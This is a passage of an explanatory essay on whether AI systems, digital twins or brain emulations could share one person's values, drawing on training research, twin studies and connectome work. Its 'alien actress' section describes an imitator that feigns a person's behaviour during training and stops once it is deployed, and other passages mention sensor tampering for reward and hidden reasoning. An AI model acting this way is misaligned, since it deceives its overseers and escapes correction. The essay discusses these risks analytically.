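Other evidence is less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reviews priorities for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. Lindsey judges that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts can both be true, because Lindsey was describing how such efforts often turn out, while Kutasov's group was looking for methods that would generalize and described the ones that did best, mainly in experiments on small and medium-sized models. Kutasov's group also says that its tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they do not cover.

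Results are similarly uneven for OpenAI's models and others. OpenAI researchers reported that reinforcement learning aimed at traits such as truthfulness improved a model's behaviour on many other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one small open model but found much weaker effects on others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. Character training can influence behaviour well beyond its examples, but nobody can yet predict how far. An AI trained to have Ruth's values would have to act on them in a house fire, even though its training would probably have included, at most, stories about fires.

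Checking its motives would be harder than checking its behaviour. Lindsey reports that recent models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning a less complete guide to why they act. Kutasov's group also found that a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with improved safety training. Similarly, a model trained on Ruth might give her opinions perfectly when asked about Ruth but different ones when asked about itself, in which case it would know her values without sharing them.

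### From human values to Ruth's

Claude's constitution describes a character that a company chose, but the method might work for other characters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about the principles they were supposed to follow, then on the usual examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents described different principles.

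Engineers could therefore try writing a constitution for Ruth. They would generate documents about her principles and stories about an AI that held them, and train a model to advise other people as she would, giving her reasons. The hardest step to reproduce would be the one that mattered most for Claude, in which a model corrected each answer against a written standard. Ruth has no such standard, and if she wrote one, it might describe her inaccurately, for example by saying that she was practically a vegetarian. Where it didn't cover a case, the model doing the corrections would probably fill the gap with something typical of people like her.

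A more common way to adapt a model is to train it on a user's ratings of its answers. Pooling ratings from many people can produce a set of preferences that none of them has. Suppose ten people compare two replies, one saying that killing a chicken doesn't matter and the other that it matters but is forgivable. Eight always prefer the first, while Ruth and one other person always prefer the second. A model that treats the ten as a single noisily rational person will assign the first reply a value ln 4, or about 1.4 units, higher than the second. It will predict that this person chooses the first reply four times out of five, although each of the ten always makes the same choice.

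Engineers can reduce this problem by giving each user her own weights. The reward that Ruth attaches to an option *x* might be

r(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x),

where the functions f measure things that people in general care about, such as taste, price and the welfare of animals, and only the weights w belong to Ruth. If there are few weights, a modest number of answers may be enough to estimate them. But nothing in the formula will stand for her house unless someone thought to include it. It also gives each chicken a single number, so it cannot reproduce her circular preferences among the three kinds and will fit a tidier Ruth instead.

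Such a system can still achieve serving fit if it keeps notes about her daughter, her house and her mixed feelings about meat, and has a reliable motive to help. To achieve sharing fit, it would need attachments of its own.

A brain-like design comes closer to that, because it could form attachments as people do. It would first need the right settings, since people differ in how strongly they feel sympathy. After that, most of what makes Ruth's values her own would have to come from experience. *Social drives 1* distinguishes innate drives from *desires*, which are concepts a person has learned to find good because they were in her mind just before a reward. Two minds with identical drives can therefore come to love different houses, and even identical twins raised in the same home become different people.

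The engineers might try to give the new mind Ruth's upbringing, using any surviving records. But if Byrnes is right, what she learned from an event depended on where her attention was, and no home video captures that. They could tell the mind about her memories, but it would then know them the way a reader knows the events of a biography. To give it the memory of the fifteen years of payments as its own, they would have to know how Ruth's brain stores those years, and by then they would have done much of the work of copying her brain.

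Ruth's relationships are a different problem, because they also depend on other people. Part of what she loves is being the person her daughter runs to, and the girl would not run to a machine just because it had the right drives.

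## Can a model trained to imitate a person stand in for them?

An imitation of Ruth would only have to predict what she would say or do. It wouldn't need her upbringing, and the engineers wouldn't have to separate her values from her mistakes. Researchers and companies already make simple imitations by giving a language model information about a real person, and they often call the result a *digital twin*. They test a twin by asking it and the person the same questions and comparing the answers.

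### Interviews and questionnaires

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, made AI twins of 1,052 Americans. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for two hours about their life and opinions, which produced a transcript of about 6,500 words. For each question put to a twin, a language model received the whole transcript and answered as that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the twins chose the same answer as their humans 69% of the time, compared with 27% for random guesses. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81% of their own answers, so the twins were about 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers.

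Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71% on that last measure, so the interviews added 14 points. But the interviews made no detectable difference to the twins' average error in five games played for real money, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone else. This is a concern for anyone who wants a model of Ruth's values, because a choice that involves giving something up is often better evidence of a value than a survey answer. In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next*, Michael Bernstein, one of Park's co-authors, says that a two-hour interview comes nowhere near capturing a whole person, though it seems enough to get a sense of their attitudes.

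A larger test was less encouraging. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions on their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers recruited 1,784 of these people for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article. To create each person's digital twin, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 all of that person's earlier answers. An accuracy of 1 means that the twin and the person gave identical answers, and a twin that is one point off on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also did.

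| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, answers from the language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the model hundreds of answers about a person's character made it only 0.002 more accurate than giving it demographic facts, a difference that could be due to chance. The answers helped the model tell people apart, but only modestly. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. The twins also varied less than real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their answers were closer to those of twins built from demographic facts than to those of the people they were meant to imitate. A twin of Ruth made this way would mostly resemble a typical woman of her age, income and politics.

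The twins also seemed to lean towards socially desirable answers, so Ruth's twin might buy the lentils. They were more knowledgeable and more rational than the participants, except in famous experiments. For example, people tend to stay with whatever option is already selected for them. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the classic result was in the model's training data. Ruth's twin might therefore give the contradictory answers to Allais's well-known questions but choose among the three chickens with perfect consistency.

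### Accuracy about Ruth and about people like her

A model can get a high accuracy score without using any information about the individual. Suppose Ruth rates from 0 to 100 how much she minds slaughter (75), how willing she is to pay for free-range meat (45) and how much she likes roast chicken (80). If the average answers are 65, 50 and 75, a program that predicts the average for everyone is off by 10, 5 and 5 points for Ruth. That makes it about 93% accurate, and its answers also rise and fall with hers from one question to the next.

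Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used four datasets to compare language models with a program that predicted each person's answer from the average of other people's answers to the same question. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation around that average the language model explained.

| Data | Accuracy of the language model | Accuracy of the average answer | Share of individual differences explained |
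|---|---|---|---|
| The new studies by Peng and colleagues | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| A survey from the 2016 US election | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average answer beat the model every time. An earlier study of Twin-2K-500 reported that its twins were 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers, close to the 85% Park and colleagues found. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that calculation, the model scored 89% and the average answer 93%. Park's interviews clearly added something to demographic facts, but we can't tell from the 85% how much of a twin's success was specific to its human. Peng and colleagues also point out that it is hard to judge how far the interviews had already covered the survey's questions, because the data are not public.

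The people in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their differences from the average persisted, so most of this variation was not noise, which no model could predict. Of those 61 percentage points, 6 came from people who generally tended to answer higher or lower, and 55 came from people's responses to particular questions, such as Ruth's unusual combination of enjoying chicken and dreading slaughter. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

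The model did best on questions about public policy, where it recovered roughly a quarter of the question-specific part. On the other questions it recovered less than 1%. Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the descriptions lacked the relevant facts or the model failed to use them. The model probably missed some, because a simple statistical method with the same records explained 15% of the individual differences in Twin-2K-500, though it could also learn from other people's answers to each question. Training the models further on human answers brought the spread of predictions close to the real spread in the new studies, but it reduced the question-specific part they recovered by more than half in those studies and by about nine-tenths in Twin-2K-500.

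Organizing a person's survey record better helps a model predict their answers. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that identifies what the answer to a question depends on, then searches the person's other answers for evidence about it. In 600 test cases from Twin-2K-500, a small OpenAI model matched people's exact answers 57% of the time with the whole survey record and 62% with the reorganized version. These rates still partly reflect how most people answer, not just information about the individual.

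Most people leave a messier record than an interview or a survey. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four older language models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate, and longer records did not reliably help. The models did best on people with middling scores and often gave middling answers for people at the extremes. Current models may do better, but if they share this weakness, an average error would hide it. The weakness would probably affect predictions about someone who switches off the television at the sight of an abattoir, since that person is probably not in the middle of the range.

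### Predicting a patient's choice

If Ruth were unconscious in hospital, someone might have to guess whether she would want a treatment. A model that guessed well would have a limited kind of serving fit, and it would only have to guess better than her relatives. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used the sort of data found in medical records, and a third added more about personal preferences. All three did better than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. How much this tells us about individuals depends on how common each answer is. If 65% of people wanted resuscitation, a doctor who assumed that everyone did would be right 65% of the time.

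Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4 on 50 artificial patients, whose answers they generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in survival, cost and side effects on daily life. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Real patients may be harder to predict, since their reasons for refusing a treatment are seldom limited to a few listed features.

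Some researchers have proposed training a language model on a patient's messages, posts and purchases to answer on her behalf. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that such a model is useful only if the patient's record already shows what she wanted. In that case her family could read the evidence themselves, and they would also see when she wrote it and whether she was joking. If the record contains nothing relevant, the model relies on patterns from the general population and expresses them in the patient's style, which her family may mistake for knowledge of her wishes. Marchegiani recommends a search tool that shows the family her original statements with their dates and context.

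The dilemma is not quite complete, because a model might combine a hundred weak clues, none of which expresses a preference about treatment, into a good prediction that no relative could make. But Ahn and colleagues found that language models do this badly. A search tool would also have a practical advantage in Ruth's case, because it would show her remark about being practically a vegetarian next to her receipts.

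### Sounding like someone

Imitating a person's style is easier, at least when the person has published a great deal. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes a test with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote answers to ten philosophical questions. Researchers trained a version of GPT-3 to write like him and collected four more answers to each question from it. They asked 425 people to pick out Dennett's own answers. Random guesses would have been right 20% of the time, and people without a background in philosophy did little better. The 25 experts on his work were right only 51% of the time.

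That was impressive for a model that is now very old. But the experts judged whether an answer sounded like Dennett's, and they could mistake one for his even if he would have disagreed with it. Passing this test requires less than predicting what he would say, and much less than caring about what he cared about.

*Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes an attempt to imitate a person in more respects. The name comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a man who expects to die wants to leave a model of himself to help his son. To make such a model, a person writes a list of a few hundred facts about himself, starting with those that best predict his behaviour. A language model takes his style from examples of his writing and thoughts, and can look up his memories in a separate file. It also gets about 30 rules for using all this material. The person then talks to the model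 and corrects its mistakes, sometimes with instructions as simple as "be less rude".

After about a month's work, Turchin estimated that the model of himself got 70% of the facts about his life right, captured 20% of his style and personality, and had almost none of his original ideas. These are one man's estimates of one model, but their order is plausible because facts are much easier to write down than whatever produces a new idea. Ruth could write that she loves her daughter, but the model would have to infer from that sentence what she would do out of love in situations she had never described.

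The character is also different from the system that produces it. The instructions describe the language model as a superintelligence that can create a model of a person, and Turchin and Sitelew acknowledge that the system may know far more than the person it imitates. If a sideload of Ruth says that it would carry its daughter out of a fire, the system is predicting what Ruth would say, and nothing in it need play the role that love plays in her. The sideload might also claim her house, as a copy with sharing fit would, because Ruth would claim it. We can't tell from its words alone whether it shares her motives or only predicts how she expresses them.

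### The case for imitation

The missing motives might not matter if the predictions were good enough. AI theorists Michael K. Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue that imitation learning is probably *existentially safe*, meaning unlikely to cause human extinction. The basic reason is that an imitator doesn't search for whatever action achieves the most. A system trained by reward might discover that tampering with a sensor brings more reward than keeping Ruth's daughter safe. An imitator of Ruth would give that plan a low probability, however much reward it would bring, because Ruth wouldn't do it.

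An accurate imitation of Ruth would then be about as dangerous as Ruth, or as many copies of her who never got tired. This safety claim is modest, since it could be true even if the imitation disagreed with her about the house.

In a follow-up paper, Cohen and colleagues are more pessimistic about how imitators behave in unfamiliar situations. For example, many models fit the record of Ruth's ordinary Thursdays equally well but make different predictions about what she would do in a house fire. A careful predictor that has never observed her in a fire will give some probability to actions she would never take. If it gives them a combined probability of one in a thousand and makes a million such choices, it will do something she never would about a thousand times.

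### The alien actress

Yudkowsky objects that an imitator may have to be cleverer than the person it imitates. He compares it to an alien actress playing a human, who has to work out what a human would do in each scene, whereas a human just does it.

To see why prediction can be harder than being the person, suppose that each Thursday Ruth has a 90% chance of choosing chicken and a 10% chance of choosing lentils. A perfect copy of her would have the same chances. If the engineers compared one choice by the copy with one choice by Ruth, the two would match with probability

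0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A program that always chose chicken would match her 90% of the time, so training that rewarded matches would favor the program over the perfect copy. With longer actions, such as writing an email, even a perfect copy would hardly ever produce exactly the same words as her, so the engineers would learn almost nothing from comparing the two.

They can avoid this by asking the model for a probability instead of a choice. If the model gives probability *p* to whatever Ruth then does, it receives a penalty of −ln *p*. A model that always gives chicken 90% has an average penalty of

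−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33.

A model that gives chicken a 99% probability has an average penalty of about 0.47, and one that gives it 50% has an average penalty of about 0.69. The true probability gets the lowest average penalty, which is what the engineers want.

But the copy can't report that probability directly, because running it once produces only one choice of dinner, just as asking Ruth does. To estimate the probability to within about three percentage points, someone would have to run the copy from the same starting point 100 times and count how many of the dinners were chicken.

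The computation needed rises steeply when the model also has to account for what Ruth has already done. Suppose she has made ten choices this evening, each between two equally likely options, and they contain hints about her mood. The straightforward method is to simulate many evenings, keep only those in which the simulated Ruth made the same ten choices, and see what happens next. Only about one evening in 1,024 would match, so 100 usable evenings would take about 100,000 simulations. After twenty choices, it would take about 100 million.

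Training therefore favours a system that finds the probabilities with less computation than simulating Ruth again and again would take. It might reason about her from the outside. To do this well across everything she does, it might need to be more intelligent than she is, and it might have aims of its own. Playing Ruth would serve those aims during training, because training rewards good predictions. Later, when the engineers let it act, it might stop imitating her.

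This argument shows that training demands more than the ability to behave like Ruth, but not that the extra ability has to come with long-term goals. The program that always chooses chicken predicts her fairly well and has no goals, and a large network might combine millions of similarly simple shortcuts. But if the network doesn't work as Ruth does, its agreement with her in familiar situations is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. Current twins show a mild version of this problem when they draw on the underlying model's knowledge and answer factual questions better than their humans do.

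### Training on brain recordings

One advocate of uploading has proposed removing the actress's advantage by making Ruth easier to predict. If an action follows with certainty from the model's inputs, a single simulation gives the answer and no counting is needed. The engineers would therefore record Ruth's brain activity and other measurements of her body, and give these to the model along with her circumstances. With enough of this information, predicting her next action might be no harder than simulating her.

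Very recent recordings would make the task too easy. A recording from a tenth of a second before Ruth picks up the chicken may already contain the command to her hand, and the model could learn to read that command without learning anything about how she decides. The engineers would therefore use such recordings only at the start of training, then move to steadily older ones. The model might have to predict her choice from a recording made a second earlier, when she was comparing the chicken with the lentils, and then from one made a minute earlier, when she was still thinking about her daughter's dinner. To keep predicting well, it would have to reproduce more and more of the process that leads from one state of her brain to the next.

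The proposal also requires the engineers to train the model from scratch, rather than build on a large language model as almost all of today's digital twins do. A large language model has much knowledge and skill that Ruth lacks, so it is already closer to the actress. A network that had learned only from Ruth would be less likely to start out much cleverer than she is, even if the other precautions partly failed.

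The proposal's author regards the outside world as its biggest obstacle. In the minute between the recording and the choice, Ruth's sister might ring or the shop might run out of chicken. If the model doesn't receive this information, it has to predict the sister and the shop as well as Ruth, which again favours a clever general predictor. To avoid this, the engineers would have to supply everything from outside that affects her. That would take a very carefully constructed environment, and the author doesn't know how hard it would be to build. A laboratory might manage it for a few simple choices, but could hardly do so for life with a young child, where much of what Ruth cares about would show.

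Wei Dai doubts that the imitation would generalize. He points out that machine learning systems have long had trouble in situations unlike their training, and says he has not heard of much progress on the problem despite the attention it has received. The author replies that generalization is improving quickly in practice and that researchers understand it better than they did. Recent results give some support to both views. Language models now handle many tasks they weren't specifically trained on. But Ahn and colleagues found that a model trained on answers from 170 social science experiments explained 7.6% of individual differences in those experiments and only 0.7% in 40 new ones. An ordinary model without that training explained 1.8% in the new ones.

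Those models had no brain recordings, and adding them might make a large difference. But even excellent recordings of Ruth shopping would contain little information about how she would behave in a fire. The imitation would also have to keep learning as she does, because a year of thinking about meat would change her. Even if a model predicted her perfectly on the last day of training, without further learning it would keep buying chicken every Thursday after she had decided to stop.

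## Can a brain be copied well enough to carry its values over?

An emulation of Ruth would keep learning as she does if it copied whatever in her brain does the learning. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, separates emulation from simulation on roughly this point. It defines a simulation as something that produces the same outputs as the brain by any means, and an emulation as something that produces them through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If a user asked it about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up a memory, while an emulation would either remember the event or say that it didn't.

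Nearly every step of uploading Ruth could produce a copy that passes every test of intelligence but wants different things than she does. Such a copy would be more troubling than one that couldn't speak or count, whose failure would be obvious.

### From a living brain to a running copy

Ideally, the engineers start while Ruth is alive and record her neurons firing as she does various things. They will need the recordings to work out how her cells behave and to check the finished model. The next steps require a dead brain, so an upload made this way would have no living original. The engineers preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, then cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick.

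Fixing a brain preserves its state at one moment. If Ruth died ill and frightened, her brain's chemistry at that moment might have little to do with what she usually wanted. The engineers could start the upload with the chemical levels of a typical healthy woman instead, but then part of its temperament would come from other people.

Electron microscopes photograph the slices in enough detail to show *synapses*, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. The images contain much less information about molecules, such as which signalling chemicals a cell releases and which receptors respond to them. Some of these chemicals are *neuromodulators*, such as dopamine and serotonin, which change how whole groups of neurons respond. If Ruth's upload left out their effects, it might still follow an argument about meat but watch the abattoir footage to the end. Researchers can label some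 of the molecules missing from the images by using expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve the synapses.

Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*, a complete wiring diagram. Mistakes matter more in some places than in others. The cells that release dopamine are few and lie deep in the brain, but their fibres branch through large parts of it. If the tracing missed some of those fibres, Ruth's copy could have weaker attachments than she does and still do arithmetic as well as she can.

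A connectome doesn't show how strongly one cell affects another. Engineers estimate these strengths by adjusting a model until it matches the recordings, but many different settings can match the same recordings and still give different predictions of what Ruth would do in a fire, just as different imitations of her can.

To run the model, the engineers give each neuron an equation. A simple and common choice is the *leaky integrate-and-fire* neuron, whose voltage V follows

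τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + RI.

Incoming current I pushes the voltage V away from its resting level V₀, and the voltage leaks back at a speed set by τ. R is the cell's electrical resistance. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The engineers also have to add *plasticity*, the rules by which experience strengthens or weakens connections. Without plasticity, the upload could think about meat for a year and retain none of its conclusions. If the rules were slightly wrong, it would learn, but it might come to love and dread different things than Ruth would have.

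Finally, the upload needs a body, real or virtual, to send it sights and sounds and carry out its commands. Ruth's body also supplies hormones, hunger and tiredness. On Friday evening she wants a burger partly because her stomach is empty, so an upload with no stomach might not want one.

### What researchers have mapped and recorded

No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each cell and each firing. The table shows the state of the field in late 2025, according to the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues.

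| Animal | Neurons | Wiring imaged synapse by synapse | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times over | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain, with corrections unfinished | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million, near the surface |
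| Human | About 86 billion | About 0.00007% of the brain | Hundreds at most |

Work on flies has advanced furthest. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Another team published a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord in Nature in June 2026. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that much of the fly's behaviour depends on local circuits. The cells that drive a body part, including those that release hormones, are influenced mostly by sensors in the same part, so a brain scanned without its body would lose these loops.

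### The virtual fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) said its behaviour was 91% accurate and listed just four ingredients: which neurons connect, how many synapses join them, which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the leaky integrate-and-fire equation.

The brain came from a model that Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, published with colleagues in 2024. It has about 127,400 neurons, and the strength of each connection is

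± W × (number of synapses),

with a plus sign for neurons that excite others and a minus sign for those that inhibit them. W is a single number for the whole brain. The researchers chose it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a feeding neuron at about 80% of its maximum. They then used the model to predict the results of 164 experiments, mostly on feeding and grooming, and got 91% right. Andregg's figure apparently comes from this test, which concerned a brain model without a body.

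Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company connected a model of a fly's brain to a virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in a virtual world activate sensory neurons in the model, and the model's outputs adjust the body's movements. The fly walks towards a virtual banana, stops to groom when dust collects on it, and eats. But Eon uses only a handful of the more than a thousand neurons that carry commands down from a real fly's brain. These act like a steering wheel and pedals, directing separate controllers that were trained with machine learning to copy how real flies move. Vision is simulated but "decorative", since it hardly affects what the fly does.

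Eon Systems also acknowledges that its virtual fly largely lacks internal states, plasticity, learning and hormonal changes, and that it doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover behaviour. A real fly that has just eaten responds to sugar differently from a hungry one. The virtual fly has some of a real fly's skill at feeding, but nothing like the hunger that makes a real fly want to feed.

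The walking of Eon's fly is weak evidence about fly brains. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm brain to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate the worm's outputs into leg movements. That fly also walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu accepts that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy". The feeding and grooming predictions are better evidence, because researchers checked them against living flies.

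### Mice and people

Mice would be a better test for values, since they are mammals that nurse and protect their young. The largest piece of mouse brain researchers have densely traced is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the traces another $7–21 billion. Newer tracing software makes far fewer mistakes, which may reduce the cost of correction to about that of imaging. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) considers a coarse working model of the mouse brain feasible within five years and a primate one in about ten. However, a coarse model would not necessarily preserve anything a particular mouse had learned to like.

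The largest human sample is about a cubic millimetre of cortex removed during epilepsy surgery. It contains about 16,000 cells, and people had fully corrected 104 of them when the data came out. At current speeds, imaging a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Recording neurons is harder than imaging them. Surgeons have used probes to record up to about 100 neurons at once, typically for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain may never be possible.

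Computing power is less of an obstacle. A Chinese-led team has run a model with 86 billion neurons, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. But the team fitted it to ordinary brain scans, which average over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so the model is the size of a human brain but doesn't capture the detail of any particular person's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

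### Davidad's plan

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a more ambitious timetable, with human uploads before 2040 given unlimited funding. The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, proposed the plan after earlier work on emulating a worm. He thinks engineers can ignore most of what is in a brain cell, and his argument for this starts from how fast people react.

A person can react in a fraction of a second, so single neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can only diffuse across the gap at a synapse, so everything else in a quick thought must be electrical. Electrical signals depend on voltage differences, which in brain tissue exist only across membranes. All the processing must therefore happen in membranes and synapses, and engineers copying a brain can leave out processes such as gene regulation.

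Davidad thinks a brain scan would probably have to capture more than a wiring diagram. Neurons' membranes contain many kinds of protein that turn chemical signals into electrical ones, and he expects at least dozens of them to affect processing in different ways. The scan would have to measure the density of each kind across every neuron. He would do this with expansion microscopy, using coloured fluorescent tags that work like barcodes. He puts the chance that these proteins will be a serious obstacle at about 70%. He sees about a 30% chance of a further problem with *glia*, the brain's non-neuronal cells, whose role in thinking is uncertain.

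By one estimate, X-rays from a particle accelerator could image a whole human brain in about a year. They can distinguish few kinds of molecule, but they would still offer a faster route if the size of a synapse revealed enough about its strength.

Engineers could test the method on small clumps of human neurons grown in the lab. They would record the neurons firing, then slice, scan and simulate them, and compare the simulated activity with the recordings. This seems a sensible way to begin, though a clump of neurons has no values, so the test couldn't show whether copying preserves them. Another participant in the discussion worries that researchers could adjust a flexible model until it fitted the recordings well, and not notice that its mechanism was wrong.

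### Byrnes's case against copying blindly

Byrnes also wants someone to map a human connectome, but he doubts that engineers could turn the map into a working mind without understanding what the parts are for. One of his best examples is the hormone oxytocin. While a baby suckles, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes, and each burst releases a pulse of oxytocin that makes her milk flow. An engineer who knows this can simply program a pulse every few minutes. Researchers took decades to reproduce the rhythm from the properties of individual cells, even though the cells were unusually easy to study and everyone knew what the model had to do. The rhythm depends partly on chemicals that the cells release from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. This difficulty matters for copying values because Byrnes also looks for the sources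 of sympathy in the hypothalamus.

His example of a food aversion is closer to Ruth's values. An animal that tastes something new and feels sick a few hours later learns to avoid it, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Certain neurons in the cortex seem to link the taste to the later sickness through two chemical changes. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and one fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. Researchers who tested those neurons for a few minutes at a time, assuming that only the last few seconds mattered, would get baffling results.

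Byrnes lists many more complications. Some junctions in the thalamus join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three works backwards. Neurons can store information by changing which genes are active, and gene activity in glia can change over hours. Many receptors start chains of reactions inside the cell that can affect almost anything, over almost any period. The wiring of *C. elegans* has been public since 1986, yet nobody can reproduce everything the worm does from a model of its 302 neurons. Byrnes doesn't treat this failure as decisive, partly because davidad knows that work well and is still hopeful.

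Most of these oddities may not matter. But engineers who don't know what a part does can't tell whether they can leave it out, and they won't know what to fix when the simulation goes wrong. Byrnes would rather identify what each circuit is for and program that. He argues that there can be at most a few thousand such functions, because about 20,000 genes have to specify both the brain and the rest of the body.

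Davidad's argument is good evidence that membranes and synapses are enough for a quick thought. It is weaker evidence about values, because many of the processes behind them are slow. A mood lasts for hours, and love for a child grows over years. These processes affect behaviour through membranes, so a detailed scan could capture their effects up to Ruth's death. An upload that lacked the processes would start out with her attachments but might not maintain them, or form new ones, as she would have.

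### A cortex without the systems behind caring

About 16 billion of a person's 86 billion neurons are in the cortex and 69 billion are in the cerebellum. The rest of the brain has less than a billion, including those in the hypothalamus and the brainstem, where Byrnes locates the innate drives. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as covering the whole brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. A model of only the cortex and cerebellum would meet that definition, with about 99% of the neurons, but would lack those drives.

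If Byrnes is right, such a copy of Ruth would keep much of what she had learned. It could describe her daughter, predict what would upset the girl and explain why Ruth would save her first. For a while it might act as Ruth would, out of habit. But comforting the girl would bring it no reward and ignoring her would bring no penalty, so the habit would probably fade as the copy kept learning. It would then still share Ruth's judgement, but without her motives.

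Its owners might then give it a different drive, as the makers of a brain-like AI could. Byrnes imagines people training a version with ten times the cortex and a single drive to maximize a company's share price.

The available data make this kind of copy more likely. The cubic millimetres from the mouse and the human both come from the cortex. In a living mouse, scattered light prevents microscopes from distinguishing single cells more than about 1 to 1.5 millimetres down, so they can't reach most of the deep brain. Electrodes can go deeper but record from far fewer cells. Some projects aim to cover deeper regions, including an Allen Institute project to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of a mouse circuit that links these regions with the cortex. Wiring in the deep brain is easier to map than activity is to record, because dead tissue can be cut up.

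### Gaps filled by machine learning

If nobody can record most of Ruth's neurons, the missing information has to come from elsewhere. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest studying worms, fish and flies, in which researchers can measure both structure and activity, to learn how one predicts the other. Engineers would then apply the result to larger brains. Some settings in Ruth's upload would therefore be guesses based on other species, and they would be least reliable for anything unique to humans.

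Others would rely almost entirely on machine learning. One group at a workshop on emulation proposed filling a laboratory with sensors and training a network until it controlled a virtual mouse exactly as a real mouse controls its body. A second network would learn to predict the first one's settings from a brain scan, with little need for neuroscience. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller that takes its structure from the connectome and learns the rest by training. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and mentions doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

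This kind of training rewards a model for matching recordings, and the recordings are short. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on about 1.4 hours of activity from some 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva. When they tested it on a task that wasn't in its training data, its predictions generalized better for the next moment than for moments further ahead. A model of a person could have the same weakness over longer periods, behaving like her for seconds or minutes and then less and less like her.

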